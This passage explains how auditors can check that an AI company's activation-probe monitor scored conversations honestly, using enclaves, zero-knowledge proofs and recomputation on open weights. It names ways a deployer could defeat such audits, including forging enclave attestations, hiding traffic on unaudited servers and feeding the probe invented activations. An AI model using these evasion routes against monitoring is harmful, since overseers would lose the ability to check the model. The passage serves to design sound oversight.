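Theft by outsiders is easier to prevent than deception by the company under audit, because the company owns the servers. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors and forge the enclaves' signed statements. Ansari's list of threats from a dishonest deployer includes subverting such statements and lying about which model is running. A company could also send some traffic to ordinary servers that the auditor doesn't know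 about. Enclaves therefore work best when auditors also make surprise visits and compare billing totals with log totals.

Cryptographic proofs let an auditor check a monitor's score without trusting a chip. The company first publishes a hash-like commitment that fixes its weights and probe without revealing them. For a given exchange, it then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a file the auditor can check to confirm that this exact model and probe produced the logged score, without learning anything else about the weights. The proof has to cover the model's calculations up to the layer that the probe reads. Proving only the probe's own small sum would be quick, but the company could then feed the probe invented activations.

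In 2024, a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that speed, proving all of the example service's exchanges would require more than 100,000 machines running around the clock. Proving 300 random exchanges would take 75 hours of machine time, or about three machines running all day. The auditor would have to choose the exchanges after receiving the hash of the day's log, so that the company couldn't prepare honest entries only for those. Sampling makes such proofs conceivable for smaller models, but for the largest ones, recalculating the results on site still takes much less computation.

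Hosts of open-weight models can avoid most of these arrangements. An auditor can download the same public weights, install the host's probe and recompute its scores in a separate laboratory. Only the users' conversations and any private classifier or fine-tuned version would still need to be kept confidential. If the law gave a regulator the power to request such an audit, it could therefore examine a cooperative host more thoroughly than an API provider, and at lower cost.
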